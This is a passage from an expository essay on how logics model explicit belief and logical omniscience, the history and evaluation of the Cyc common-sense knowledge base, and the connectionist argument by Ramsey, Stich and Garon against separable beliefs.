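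The result also depends on the form of the sentences. Fagin and colleagues note that for sentences in general, the question is co-NP-complete in their weaker logic too. Rewriting a sentence as a list of clauses can make it exponentially longer. They consider this acceptable if a program rewrites each fact when it arrives, since single facts are usually short, but converting a large existing base all at once would be unreasonable.

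### Awareness

Levesque's agents still believe some things that no one would ascribe to them. A situation that supports p also supports "p or r" for any r. The robot has stored "the sprinkler is off", so it must explicitly believe "the sprinkler is off or the bassoon is out of tune", although it has no concept of a bassoon. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) therefore proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

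A more general difficulty is that these agents are still perfect reasoners, though in a nonstandard logic. *Reasoning About Knowledge* describes such agents as "nonstandardly" logically omniscient, and *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (1995) makes the same point about Levesque's logic and later work by Gerhard Lakemeyer. The agents miss conclusions because their logic is weaker, never because they run out of time, and they immediately believe any conclusion that follows in that logic, however hard it is to find.

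In the awareness approach, each agent has a set of worlds and a set of sentences it is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is in its awareness set and true in all its worlds. The robot can then lack beliefs about bassoons. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, distinguish two versions. With propositional awareness, an agent is aware of every sentence it could build from the simple sentences it understands. With general awareness, the set can contain any sentences, so it can include "p and q" but not "p or q".

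Both versions have a drawback. Under propositional awareness, an agent that explicitly believes p and "p implies q" also explicitly believes q, because it implicitly believes q and is aware of every part of a sentence it is aware of. The agent still believes every consequence of its beliefs that it can state in its own vocabulary, so a chess player who knows the rules and understands "White has a winning strategy" would still have to know whether it is true. General awareness avoids this by leaving chosen sentences off the list of those the agent is aware of, but then "aware" no longer has much to do with understanding.

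Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, objects to defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be trying to find out whether a certain statement follows from them. She understands the statement, so she is aware of it. If it does follow, she also implicitly believes it, so by definition she explicitly believes it while still wondering whether it is true. Gottlob Frege's Law V is a harder case, since Frege accepted it as an axiom before it turned out to lead to a contradiction. If the logic requires consistent beliefs, he could never have explicitly believed it. Without that requirement, he would have explicitly believed that it was false as soon as he was aware of its negation.

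*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) weakens the definition. In its logic, explicit knowledge implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together do not guarantee explicit knowledge. This removes the step that the mathematician example depends on. Even so, if an agent is aware of every proposition, it explicitly knows everything it implicitly knows, so it is still omniscient.

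Giordani also objects that implicit beliefs are supposed to follow from explicit ones, but awareness models do not guarantee this. The worlds and the awareness set are independent, so an agent with an empty awareness set has no explicit beliefs but may still implicitly believe that it is raining. Giordani suggests treating the agent's state as a database instead. Explicit beliefs are the propositions in the database, and implicit beliefs are those that are true in every world where the database is correct.

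### Beliefs as a list of sentences

Other logicians had taken a syntactic approach, in which a model includes an explicit list of the sentences the agent believes. No form of logical omniscience follows unless the modeler adds it. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) describes a robot with an initial set of beliefs in an internal language and a deduction process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. This closely resembles a knowledge base with an inference engine.

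Fagin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a student who knows that x + a = b but does not conclude that x = b − a, because the student lacks the rule for subtracting equal quantities from both sides. The missing rule explains this better than an incoherent situation would. A deduction model can also describe a program such as Cyc, whose inference engine leaves many consequences of its knowledge base underived. But an agent that believes everything its rules can derive is still a perfect reasoner with respect to those rules. For example, a robot with modus ponens and no limit on steps would believe the conclusion of a chain of inferences a million steps long.

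Levesque criticized the syntactic approach for making too many distinctions. "It is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "the sprinkler is on or it is raining" are different strings, so an agent's list of beliefs may include one without the other. Yet both express the same proposition, and it is strange to say that someone believes one and not the other. In his logic, the order of the disjuncts cannot matter because the same situations support both sentences.

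If the list contains propositions instead of sentences, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which a sentence is true, the order of the disjuncts no longer matters. But all logically equivalent sentences then express the same proposition, so an agent that believes one valid sentence believes them all. Fagin and colleagues prove that this is the only form of omniscience that such models force on an agent. Levesque avoids it by using situations, which can differ in which sentences they support even when those sentences are true in the same worlds. For example, "it is raining or not raining" and "the moon is full or not full" are true in the same worlds, but different situations support them.

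Levesque's criticism is persuasive as a claim about belief, but it can easily be wrong as a prediction about software, because a program that searches its memory for an exact match will find one order and miss the other.

*In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) accepts the fine distinctions. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is in its belief base. The base need not include the consequences of its members, so the order of the disjuncts matters again. Lorini objects that the usual models don't explain where an agent's possible worlds come from. His logic calculates them from the base, and an agent considers possible exactly those states in which everything in its base is true. An implicit belief is a sentence that is true in all such states that also fit the common ground, the information all the agents share.

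In Lorini's example, two agents have p in their belief bases, and agent 1's base also contains the sentence that agent 2 explicitly believes p. It is common ground that p implies q. Neither base contains q, so neither agent explicitly believes it. But q is true in every state that satisfies p and the common ground, so both agents implicitly believe it. Agent 1 also implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, because in every state that agent 1 considers possible, agent 2 has p in its base, and p and the common ground together imply q.

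Lorini proved that a small set of axioms captures this logic completely. Under these axioms, implicit beliefs are closed under implication, never contradict one another, and include all valid sentences and all explicit beliefs. He also proved that the logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given description of the agents' beliefs is consistent. Lorini and Song defined awareness in terms of the base, so that an agent is aware of a simple sentence if that sentence occurs anywhere in the base. If the base contains p and "p implies q", the agent is aware of q and implicitly believes it but does not explicitly believe it, so Giordani's mathematician can go on wondering.

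*Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini, 2025) applies the approach to groups. Suppose one delivery van has stored "the bridge is closed" and another has stored "no vehicle can cross a closed bridge". Merging their bases gives the group's explicit beliefs, and the group implicitly believes whatever can be deduced from them. The group may then implicitly believe that the bridge is impassable without either van believing it.

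### Counting the effort

A single notion of explicit belief cannot represent the difference between an answer that takes a moment and one that takes an hour. Klassen and colleagues instead define levels of belief, where a sentence is in level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k units of effort. At level 0, the agent can use a single known fact to rule out alternatives. For example, if it knows "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "the sprinkler is off", then "it is raining" is in level 0. This fixes what seemed the worst result for the robot in Levesque's original logic, where it could believe both of those sentences without believing that it is raining.

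Each further level allows one more supposition inside another. A sentence is in level 1 if there is some p such that the sentence is in level 0 both when the agent supposes p and when it supposes "not p". Suppose the robot has stored only "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "if it is raining or the sprinkler is on, the path is slippery". "The path is slippery" is not in level 0. But it follows directly if the robot supposes that it is raining, and it also follows if the robot supposes that it is not raining, because then the sprinkler must be on. The sentence is therefore in level 1. Most people would find this inference no harder than the one about the sprinkler, which suggests that the levels are only a rough measure of human effort. Klassen and colleagues say that the levels still have to be compared with human performance.

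They prove that every level includes the ones below it and contains only implicit beliefs. If the agent's information is finite, they also prove that each implicit belief appears at some level. For any fixed level k, a program can answer questions in polynomial time if the stored sentences are lists of alternatives, each a conjunction of literals. An agent with contradictory information can still derive everything at a high enough level, so one of the old consequences remains.

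The problem has a counterpart for ignorance, because an agent that knows every theorem cannot be ignorant of one. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) examines several forms of omniscience about ignorance and describes the task as finding the right balance between idealising agents and representing their logical abilities. On this view, there may be no single correct amount of reasoning to build into a definition of belief.

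### One knowledge base, several verdicts

The table shows how the definitions apply to the gardening robot, whose knowledge base contains "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "the sprinkler is off".

| Definition of explicit belief | "It is raining" | "The sprinkler is off or the bassoon is out of tune" |
|---|---|---|
| True in all possible worlds | Yes | Yes |
| Levesque's situations | No | Yes |
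| Worlds plus awareness | Yes, if the robot is aware of it | Yes, if the robot is aware of it |
| Konolige's deduction model | Yes, if its rules derive it | Yes, if its rules derive it |
| Lorini's belief bases | No | No |
| Klassen and colleagues, level 0 | Yes | Yes |

Every entry follows from its definition, so no experiment on a robot could overturn it. The proofs also give no reason to prefer one row over another as an account of what this robot believes.

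*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella 2007) compares four approaches to modelling knowledge: lists of sentences, awareness, impossible worlds (in which contradictions can be true) and algorithmic knowledge, on which an agent knows a sentence if its procedure returns "yes" for it. The paper reviews a theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. For awareness, the model gives the agent no possible worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them and the agent knows exactly the sentences in its awareness set. For impossible worlds, one world in which exactly the chosen sentences are true is enough. A list of the sentences that a program accepts therefore cannot settle which approach is right.

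The approaches differ under further conditions. If an agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible, an awareness model can no longer give it both p and "not p" as beliefs, whereas a plain list can. Halpern and Pucella point out that such conditions matter especially when probability is involved. They treat the choice of approach as a practical one that depends on the application. For example, algorithmic knowledge would suit Green's QA3, because the procedure in that approach can answer "yes", "no" or "?", and QA3's reply "no proof found" corresponds to "?".

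To choose a row for a real program, an engineer has to look at how the program handles a question. If the robot's planner searches for an exact match before deciding whether to mow, Lorini's definition fits well. If the planner first runs a fixed set of rules, Konolige's definition fits well, and the engineer can list the rules. The engineer also has to decide which sentences in memory belong to the base, because every definition in the table takes that as given. If someone mistook the robot's list of goals for its belief base, Lorini's logic would count "the lawn is mown" as an explicit belief, and all the theorems would still hold.

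## An engineering trial: Cyc

Cyc is a program that reasons from a very large knowledge base of common sense, which engineers have been writing by hand since 1984. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat left Stanford University to start it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and later moved it to his own company, Cycorp. McCarthy's airport example used sixteen premises, too few to show how a program would perform with a million. Cyc has had about a million or more since the mid-1990s.

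### The wager of 1984

Lenat had already written two programs to make discoveries without help. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a long history of the project, describes how the first, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers, but then ran out of interesting things to do. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, but it eventually stalled too. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Lenat concluded that computers that don't know a lot can't learn a lot.

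Reading was an obvious way for a program to learn a lot, but it raised the same difficulty. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) discuss a two-sentence example suggested by McCarthy, in which Napoleon dies on St. Helena and Wellington is saddened. Readers infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, although neither fact is stated. They rely on facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that people react only to events they know about and that news of a famous person's death spreads. A program that lacks such facts cannot learn them by reading, because it needs them to understand the text.

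Lenat's solution was to write the first part by hand. He later described the goal as about a million axioms, a "critical mass" that would let the program keep learning from text and data. In the progress report *CYC*, Lenat (1995) says that he and Mary Shepherd began the work thinking they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

The 1985 plan was for the team to encode 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, along with the background that each article's writer took for granted. Between ten and fifty lightly trained people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the entry for a similar subject and editing it. At a paragraph a day, this would take about 150 person-years.

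The first article the Cyc team tried was about coke, the fuel that remains after heating coal without air. It describes coke as hard, gray and porous, but doesn't mention that half a lump of coke is still coke, or that people wouldn't make coke unless it was worth more than the coal. The team had to supply such facts themselves, and found that many were general statements about fuels, physical objects and economics that would also be useful for other articles.

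This was the basis of the wager, and it made the plan testable. Each early article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. They wrote that if they could not represent an example of every kind of article after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Cycorp seems never to have published the outcome. Thirty-one years later, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, was still asking in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) whether encoding the 400 articles remained a goal and whether the team was close to achieving it.

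### From one million assertions to thirty million

By 1990 the team had shifted its focus from encoding what encyclopedias print to encoding what they leave out, which Lenat called the white space around the text. His examples include that you have to be awake to eat, that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half does not give two tables.

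The table shows how far the work had got at various dates. An assertion is one statement in the knowledge base.

| Date | Contents | Effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written axioms | A person-century | Lenat |
| 2002 | 1.5 million assertions | 600 person-years and $60 million | Stanford Magazine |
| 2012 | OpenCyc 4.0, the last public release: 239,000 concepts and 2,039,000 facts | Not stated | Davis |
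| 2016 | ResearchCyc, a larger version for licensed researchers: 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts | Not stated | Davis |
| 2022 | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years and $200 million | Liu |

These counts are hard to compare. A public release contains only part of the knowledge base, and Davis describes the facts in OpenCyc as mostly taxonomic, meaning they place things in categories. The team also rewrote the knowledge base around 1990 and sometimes shrank it on purpose. Lenat called the exact number a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one general assertion covered them all: any two occupations are probably separate unless one is a kind of the other. This made a million other assertions unnecessary, such as "surgeons are rarely masons."

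Lenat's forecasts are easier to check. According to Liu, the team estimated around 1990 that it had encoded 0.1 percent of common sense, and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 percent before it could learn mainly by reading. They expected to reach that point by 1995. A journalist reported in 1991 that Lenat put the threshold at about ten million facts. In 2001 Lenat hoped that the public would type in ten million assertions in 2002, that Cyc would match a typical person's knowledge with a hundred million by 2007, and that it would have learned everything humanity knows by 2011.

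Cyc has reached three times the 1991 threshold, and Liu found no sign that it had begun to learn on its own. A defender could argue that the total is a poor measure of Cyc's common sense, because many of the later assertions concern particular businesses. Liu agrees that this may explain why the cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, since rules that a company has already written down are easier to formalise. But a threshold that moves from one million to ten million to a hundred million is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the knowledge base still being too small.

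### Defaults, contexts and arguments

Cyc began with frames, which are records with named slots for an object's properties. A slot can easily hold the color of coke, but it is awkward for stating that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something. The team therefore moved to a language based on first-order logic, with extensions that let engineers write assertions about beliefs and desires, other assertions, and the circumstances in which an assertion holds.

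Cyc's language, CycL, looks much like Lisp. Liu illustrates it with three statements, shown here without the prefix CycL puts on its constants: `(isa Socrates MaleHuman)`, `(genls MaleHuman Human)` and `(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`. The second means that all male humans are human, and the third means that anything human is mortal. An inference engine can derive from these that Socrates is mortal. Observers can read the general rule directly, so Cyc fits clause (a) of Smith's hypothesis as clearly as the Prolog program about snow does.

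Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. CycL distinguishes them from assertions that hold without exception, so "birds can fly" can be overridden when someone adds that a particular bird is a penguin. Defaults also handle the Advice Taker's problem of the car without fuel. Doyle's system needed the exception listed in the reason. A Cyc engineer can instead write a separate assertion that cars without fuel do not run, which then counts against the conclusion that the man can drive.

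Once assertions can conflict, the program needs a way to choose between them. In early versions, every assertion carried a number for how certain it was, which Lenat came to see as a trap. He gives 0.99982 as the kind of number an engineer might make up for the chance of seeing another person's nose. Any two numbers have an order, so an engineer who picks one also ranks that assertion against hundreds of thousands of others, most of them written by colleagues. Builders of other systems had ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. Cyc now uses numbers only where statistics exist. Otherwise, an engineer can state that one assertion is less likely than another, and the program collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

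Cyc handles a different kind of conflict with contexts, which its engineers also call microtheories. Each assertion belongs to a context, and each context rests on certain assumptions. In an example from Stanford Magazine, one context contains the assertion that vampires don't exist and another contains the assertion that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc can therefore answer questions about the novel without concluding that vampires exist.

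The sentence about Dracula is in Cyc's memory and has effects, but only within the story, much as people use a supposition without accepting it. So to tell from Cyc's assertions what it believes, someone must first decide which contexts describe the real world. Liu reports that ResearchCyc had more than 20,000 contexts by 2010, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and that a trained engineer could take several minutes to decide where to put a new assertion.

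### Seeing a nose in the dark

Lenat uses the question of whether Ann can see Bob's nose when they are in a completely dark cellar to illustrate how contexts and arguments work together.

1. The context for everyday life contains the assertion that you can usually see other people's noses. It assumes, among other things, that the people involved are sighted and that there is enough light.
2. The context for total darkness contains the assertion that you cannot see anything.
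3. The question is about a dark cellar, so the program works in the context for total darkness. It may bring in the assertion about noses, but only together with the assumptions that the two contexts do not share. The assertion then reads: if there is enough light, you can usually see other people's noses.
4. There is not enough light in the cellar, so the imported assertion gives no reason to think that Ann can see the nose.
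5. The assertion about darkness gives a reason to think that she cannot, and nothing opposes it. The answer is no.

The two assertions seemed to contradict each other only because their assumptions were missing. A real conflict needs the other mechanism. Suppose Ann and Bob are in a bright room and Bob is wearing a surgical mask. The assertion about noses now applies and supports the conclusion that Ann can see Bob's nose, while an assertion that opaque things hide whatever they cover supports the conclusion that she can't. If an engineer has recorded that the assertion about noses fails more often than the one about covering, the program can prefer the second argument.

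The method depends on the engineers' foresight. If nobody had listed adequate light among the assumptions of everyday life, step 3 would have imported the assertion about noses without any condition, and the program would have had an argument for each answer. Liu repeats a story from Cyc's early years, in which the program concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting. Its engineers had told it that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

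### Finding the right assertions

Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless facts would find the relevant ones. Cyc is the most thorough attempt to answer him by building such a machine, and much of its method for finding relevant facts turned out to be outside the sentences that state its knowledge.

Lenat wrote that the team "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency". Cyc, unlike Green's QA3, may therefore miss a proof however long it runs. No program could avoid this with a language as rich as CycL, because no procedure can derive everything that follows in higher-order logic.

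Cyc has many specialised inference engines. Liu describes one for categories that exclude each other. A general engine could deduce from the definition of exclusion that Socrates is not a teacup, but it might take many steps. The specialised engine has ready-made rules, which it applies as soon as exclusion appears in a question. One rule is that if two categories exclude each other, so do their subcategories. When Cyc failed to answer a question in time, the engineers would often ask a human expert how they had solved it, then add the expert's shortcut to the system as new assertions or a new engine. Cyc had two such engines in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 by the end of Lenat's life. The engines post partial results to a shared workspace, and other modules decide which engines to try. By 2007 the team had noticed that switching off the most general engine made the whole system faster,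 and in 2010 they switched it off permanently.

Cyc uses both statements and procedures, so it did not settle the old debate between them in favour of statements. Lenat separated the system's knowledge from its methods for reasoning efficiently with that knowledge, and much of the reasoning part is program code. Cyc's engineers wrote some sentences about other sentences, such as the comparisons of likelihood, but procedures largely determine what the system tries next, as Winograd would have expected.

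Cyc's failures are hard to interpret. When it can't answer a question, the needed sentence may be missing, the inference engines may not find it in time, or they may prefer a wrong argument. Davis points out that Cyc needs enough rules, but that keeping the program from being distracted by the wrong ones is probably harder.

### What outsiders could check

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly, in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. *CYC: Building HAL*, a later account of the visit, reports that Cyc impressed him as an experiment but seemed unstable and not ready for more than a narrow range of behaviours. He had brought a list of questions but never got to ask them. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking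 Machine*, a 2001 mailing-list post, infers from Pratt's report that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led Pratt to expect.

One missing fact is weak evidence, since an engineer could have quickly added it. The questions Pratt did not ask are stronger evidence, because he had written them to suit the published descriptions of Cyc. Still, he was one visitor who had one brief session with a version containing about a third of the assertions Cyc had by 2002. Pratt thought more assertions would not help, and he wanted researchers to improve how programs reason with facts. Lenat dismissed this as physics envy, the hope of finding an equation for thought that would fit on a T-shirt.

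Nobody has replaced Pratt's session with a proper evaluation, and Davis explains why that would be difficult. Cyc has no specific job on which to measure its performance, unlike a translation program. One could check a sample of its assertions, but nearly all would presumably be true because people wrote them by hand. Measuring how much common sense Cyc lacks would be more informative, but nobody has a list of common sense to compare it with. Newcomers also find Cyc hard to use and even harder to inspect, so any test would depend on Cycorp's cooperation.

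Cycorp gave outsiders little material for studying Cyc. Davis wrote that the last extensive description of Cyc dated from 1990, and that the few published examples mostly combined reasoning about categories with simple restrictions on which words go together. *Question templates in the CycIC training set* includes an example of this kind of reasoning. An imaginary town allows entertainment events only in the graveyard, card games only in the campground and board games only in the town square. Daisy is watching a movie, so she must be in the graveyard. Reaching this answer requires classifying movies as entertainment. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people had confused this fragment with the whole of Cyc, and ResearchCyc closed around 2019.

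Davis cites researchers who reported success using Cyc to improve web searches, answer questions and analyse intelligence. Stanford Magazine reports that Cyc easily won a 1998 Defense Department competition for intelligent databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, and one early project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. In its 2021 brochure, *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*, Cycorp claimed tens of millions of rules and contrasted Cyc with machine learning, which the company said could not explain its results. Davis says the one certain thing about Cyc from the outside is that customers have paid Cycorp's bills for decades. But Liu found that every known commercial use relied on standard methods that larger companies also sell, and found no evidence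 that general common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

Verdicts on Cyc are harsh on the whole. Davis wrote that AI researchers generally regard it as "a very elaborate failure", and that this view is common even among specialists in knowledge representation, who might be expected to sympathise. When researchers need facts about the world, they turn to Wikipedia or to simpler collections. This is better evidence than any single critic's opinion because it shows what they use in their work, though it could also reflect how hard Cyc was to obtain and learn.

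Cyc's defenders make a narrower case. Marcus's obituary for Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (2023), quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus called Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale up to significant portions of common sense, and said that no other knowledge base could express as wide a range of human thoughts. The claim about the range of Cyc's language is plausible, because most large industrial knowledge bases store only simple relations between things. Outsiders have been unable to check the claim about scale. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" whose lesson was that representing the world takes more than logic, though he admitted that he had never managed to use it.

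### The police and the demonstrators

In 1995 Lenat compared two sentences to explain the reason for writing common sense by hand: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". "They" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators would find the task trivial.

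Language models, which learn by predicting text, now routinely resolve pronouns like these, so statistics turned out to be enough. Lenat was thinking of much simpler statistics. Elsewhere in the article he discusses a typing error in a sentence about resting bare toes on a warm wooden "sock", where the writer meant "dock". Counting which words appear near each other would favour the error, because "sock" and "toes" often occur together. Such counts also fail on the police sentences, which differ by a single verb. A language model's prediction depends on the whole passage, and training rewards it for using anything there that helps predict the next word, including who is likely to fear violence.

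The broader record supports the same conclusion. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report significant progress on several of Cyc's original uses, including machine translation, speech understanding, information retrieval and the correction of spelling and grammar. They attribute much of this progress to neural networks, software agents and knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple relations between things. Their paper came out of a workshop whose participants wanted to build a successor to Cyc, and Forbus is one of its authors, so they had no motive to exaggerate what other methods had achieved.

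Lenat also claimed that understanding such sentences takes knowledge of the world, and this claim has survived. Chaudhri and colleagues agree that language models do very well on tasks that need such knowledge, but they add that the knowledge is mostly implicit and that nobody can formally guarantee when a model will use it. Lenat was wrong to suppose that people had to hand-code this knowledge before a program could learn anything from text. Through the same training, language models gradually got better both at predicting text and at using the knowledge that text takes for granted.

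Lenat was still making the case for formal knowledge in *From Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which argues that language models are trained to be plausible but not necessarily correct, and that any trustworthy general AI will need to combine them with a formal approach. Chaudhri and colleagues hold a similar view about income tax, where the rules already exist in writing and errors are expensive. These are arguments for storing some sentences where people need to check the reasoning, which is a much smaller claim than the wager of 1984. In 1995 Lenat had asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense, and answered that nobody knew. Chaudhri and colleagues quoted him thirty years later and thought the question was still open.

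### What kind of trial it was

Cyc tested whether hand-written sentences, with engines to reason from them, would be enough in practice to produce general common sense and then learning from books. As far as anyone outside Cycorp can tell, they were not enough after 2,000 person-years of work. This is strong evidence against Lenat's forecasts but weaker evidence against the method, because Cyc was a single project with its own choices of language, contexts and engines, and because Cycorp published too little for anyone to say which part fell short. Smith's weak version of the hypothesis, that one can build a knowing machine out of such structures, could still be true, but anyone who defends it now has to explain why Cyc failed after so much work.

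The trial could not have shown that intelligence requires stored sentences. If Cyc had learned to read in 1995, that would have proved that one approach works without ruling out others. The evidence on whether stored sentences are necessary comes from the systems that now do the tasks intended for Cyc without a hand-written knowledge base. What that evidence shows depends on whether those systems contain something sentence-like that nobody put there.

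The size of Cyc's knowledge base also doesn't settle whether Cyc believes what it stores. Cyc does better than an ordinary database on the conditions concerned with use. It treats the sentence about Dracula differently from the sentence that vampires don't exist, it combines assertions that different engineers wrote years apart, and it can drop a default conclusion when someone enters a better argument. It does least well on guiding action, because it mostly answers questions. A hundred million assertions would improve its answers but would not resolve the objection about meaning. When Cyc concluded that the melted bronze was still a statue, its engineers saw the mistake because they knew what statues look like. Cyc could only have found it by comparing the conclusion with another sentence, which nobody had written yet.

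## Small neural networks and the case against separate beliefs

An engineer can search Cyc for the statement that vampires don't exist, but a trained neural network has no list of statements to search. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built two tiny networks to show what this might mean for belief. Stich had earlier argued that some stored information, such as a speaker's grammar, is not belief. He and his colleagues now asked whether beliefs exist at all.

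### Sixteen sentences, then seventeen

Network A judges whether simple sentences about dogs, cats and fish are true. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence is encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output close to 1 means "true" and one close to 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "cats have gills". They used backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

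They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". Adding this sentence to a knowledge base would add one line, but the two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. The researchers also could not find a place in Network A for any single sentence. A network of this shape has 68 weights, and many of them help to produce each answer.

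Comparing the two networks proves little by itself, since networks trained on identical sentences usually end up with different weights if they start from different random values. The input codes also differ in a way that allows a shortcut. Every feature of dogs and cats has a code with at least four ones, while the codes for scales, fins and gills have two each. A network could get all sixteen sentences right by responding to the number of ones and to whether the animal is a fish, without storing each sentence separately. This might explain why Network A correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training data. Ramsey and colleagues cite these answers to show that such networks can generalise. But a network that has learned one regularity does not need sixteen separate records, and the result does not show how a network would store unrelated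 facts.

### Alice's two reasons

Ramsey and colleagues compared the networks with what they took to be the ordinary idea of belief. On that idea, beliefs have meanings, they cause actions and other beliefs, and a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Someone might wake from a nap, for instance, having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

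Their main example is about which belief causes an action. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either belief, together with the matching desire, could have caused her to go to the office, but we ordinarily suppose that there is a fact about which one did. Perhaps she went to see her assistant and the e-mail played no part, although she might have gone for the e-mail if she hadn't wanted to talk to him.

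If a program stores sentences, an engineer can trace which ones it used to reach a decision. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which pieces of information Network A used. The weights that encode "dogs have fur" also encode "cats have paws", so nobody can say that one was active and the other idle.

They also argued that the networks which "believe" that dogs have fur have nothing else in common. Networks A and B both encode this information, and so would networks trained on a few more or fewer sentences, but no description in terms of weights and units picks out just these networks. Ordinary psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real group whose members behave in predictable ways. But the same argument would also deny that Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally share a belief, since they use different notations and computations and may have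 no more in common internally than two networks do. Anyone who thinks that both robots believe what Mary believes will say that the networks share a belief too.

### What follows if memory works this way

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist. This applies only to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units with no natural interpretation as symbols, and describe thinking itself rather than how the brain carries out some sentence-based process. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that such networks are the best account of human memory, and thought it too early to tell.

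Replacing a theory doesn't always mean rejecting the things it described. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's account of how the planets move without denying that planets exist. Caloric, the fluid that was supposed to carry heat, disappeared from science because nothing in the new theory resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues thought science would abandon beliefs as it had abandoned caloric, though they admitted that such decisions are judgment calls. They also recognised that someone who is sure beliefs exist could reverse the argument and conclude that these networks are inaccurate models of memory.

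The networks are weak evidence against Smith's strong version of the hypothesis, because Network A is a poor candidate for a knower. It outputs "true" or "false" for a sentence in a fixed code, does nothing else with the information, and needs retraining to change its answers. But it does show that a system can hold information about several propositions without a readable part for each.

### Where the separate beliefs might be

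Critics suggested that the networks might contain separate beliefs in a disguised form. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could find it at a glance, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. The weights might hold propositions in a similar way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to show that such a discovery was likely.

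Another proposal identifies beliefs with patterns of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces a different pattern. But a network can have only one pattern of activation at a time, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. So some critics identified the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied with an example in which a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either fact or both. In Network A, the dispositions all depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could contribute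 to a conclusion while another did not.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, saw no reason to accept an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a belief can cause something only if a separate, identifiable part of the network embodies it. A pattern spread over many units can also be a cause. She compared beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists can say causes the disease even if biochemistry doesn't treat the underlying structure as a significant unit. The example is a poor one because researchers had already traced the disease to a single change in the DNA, a clearly separate structure, but her general point doesn't depend on it.

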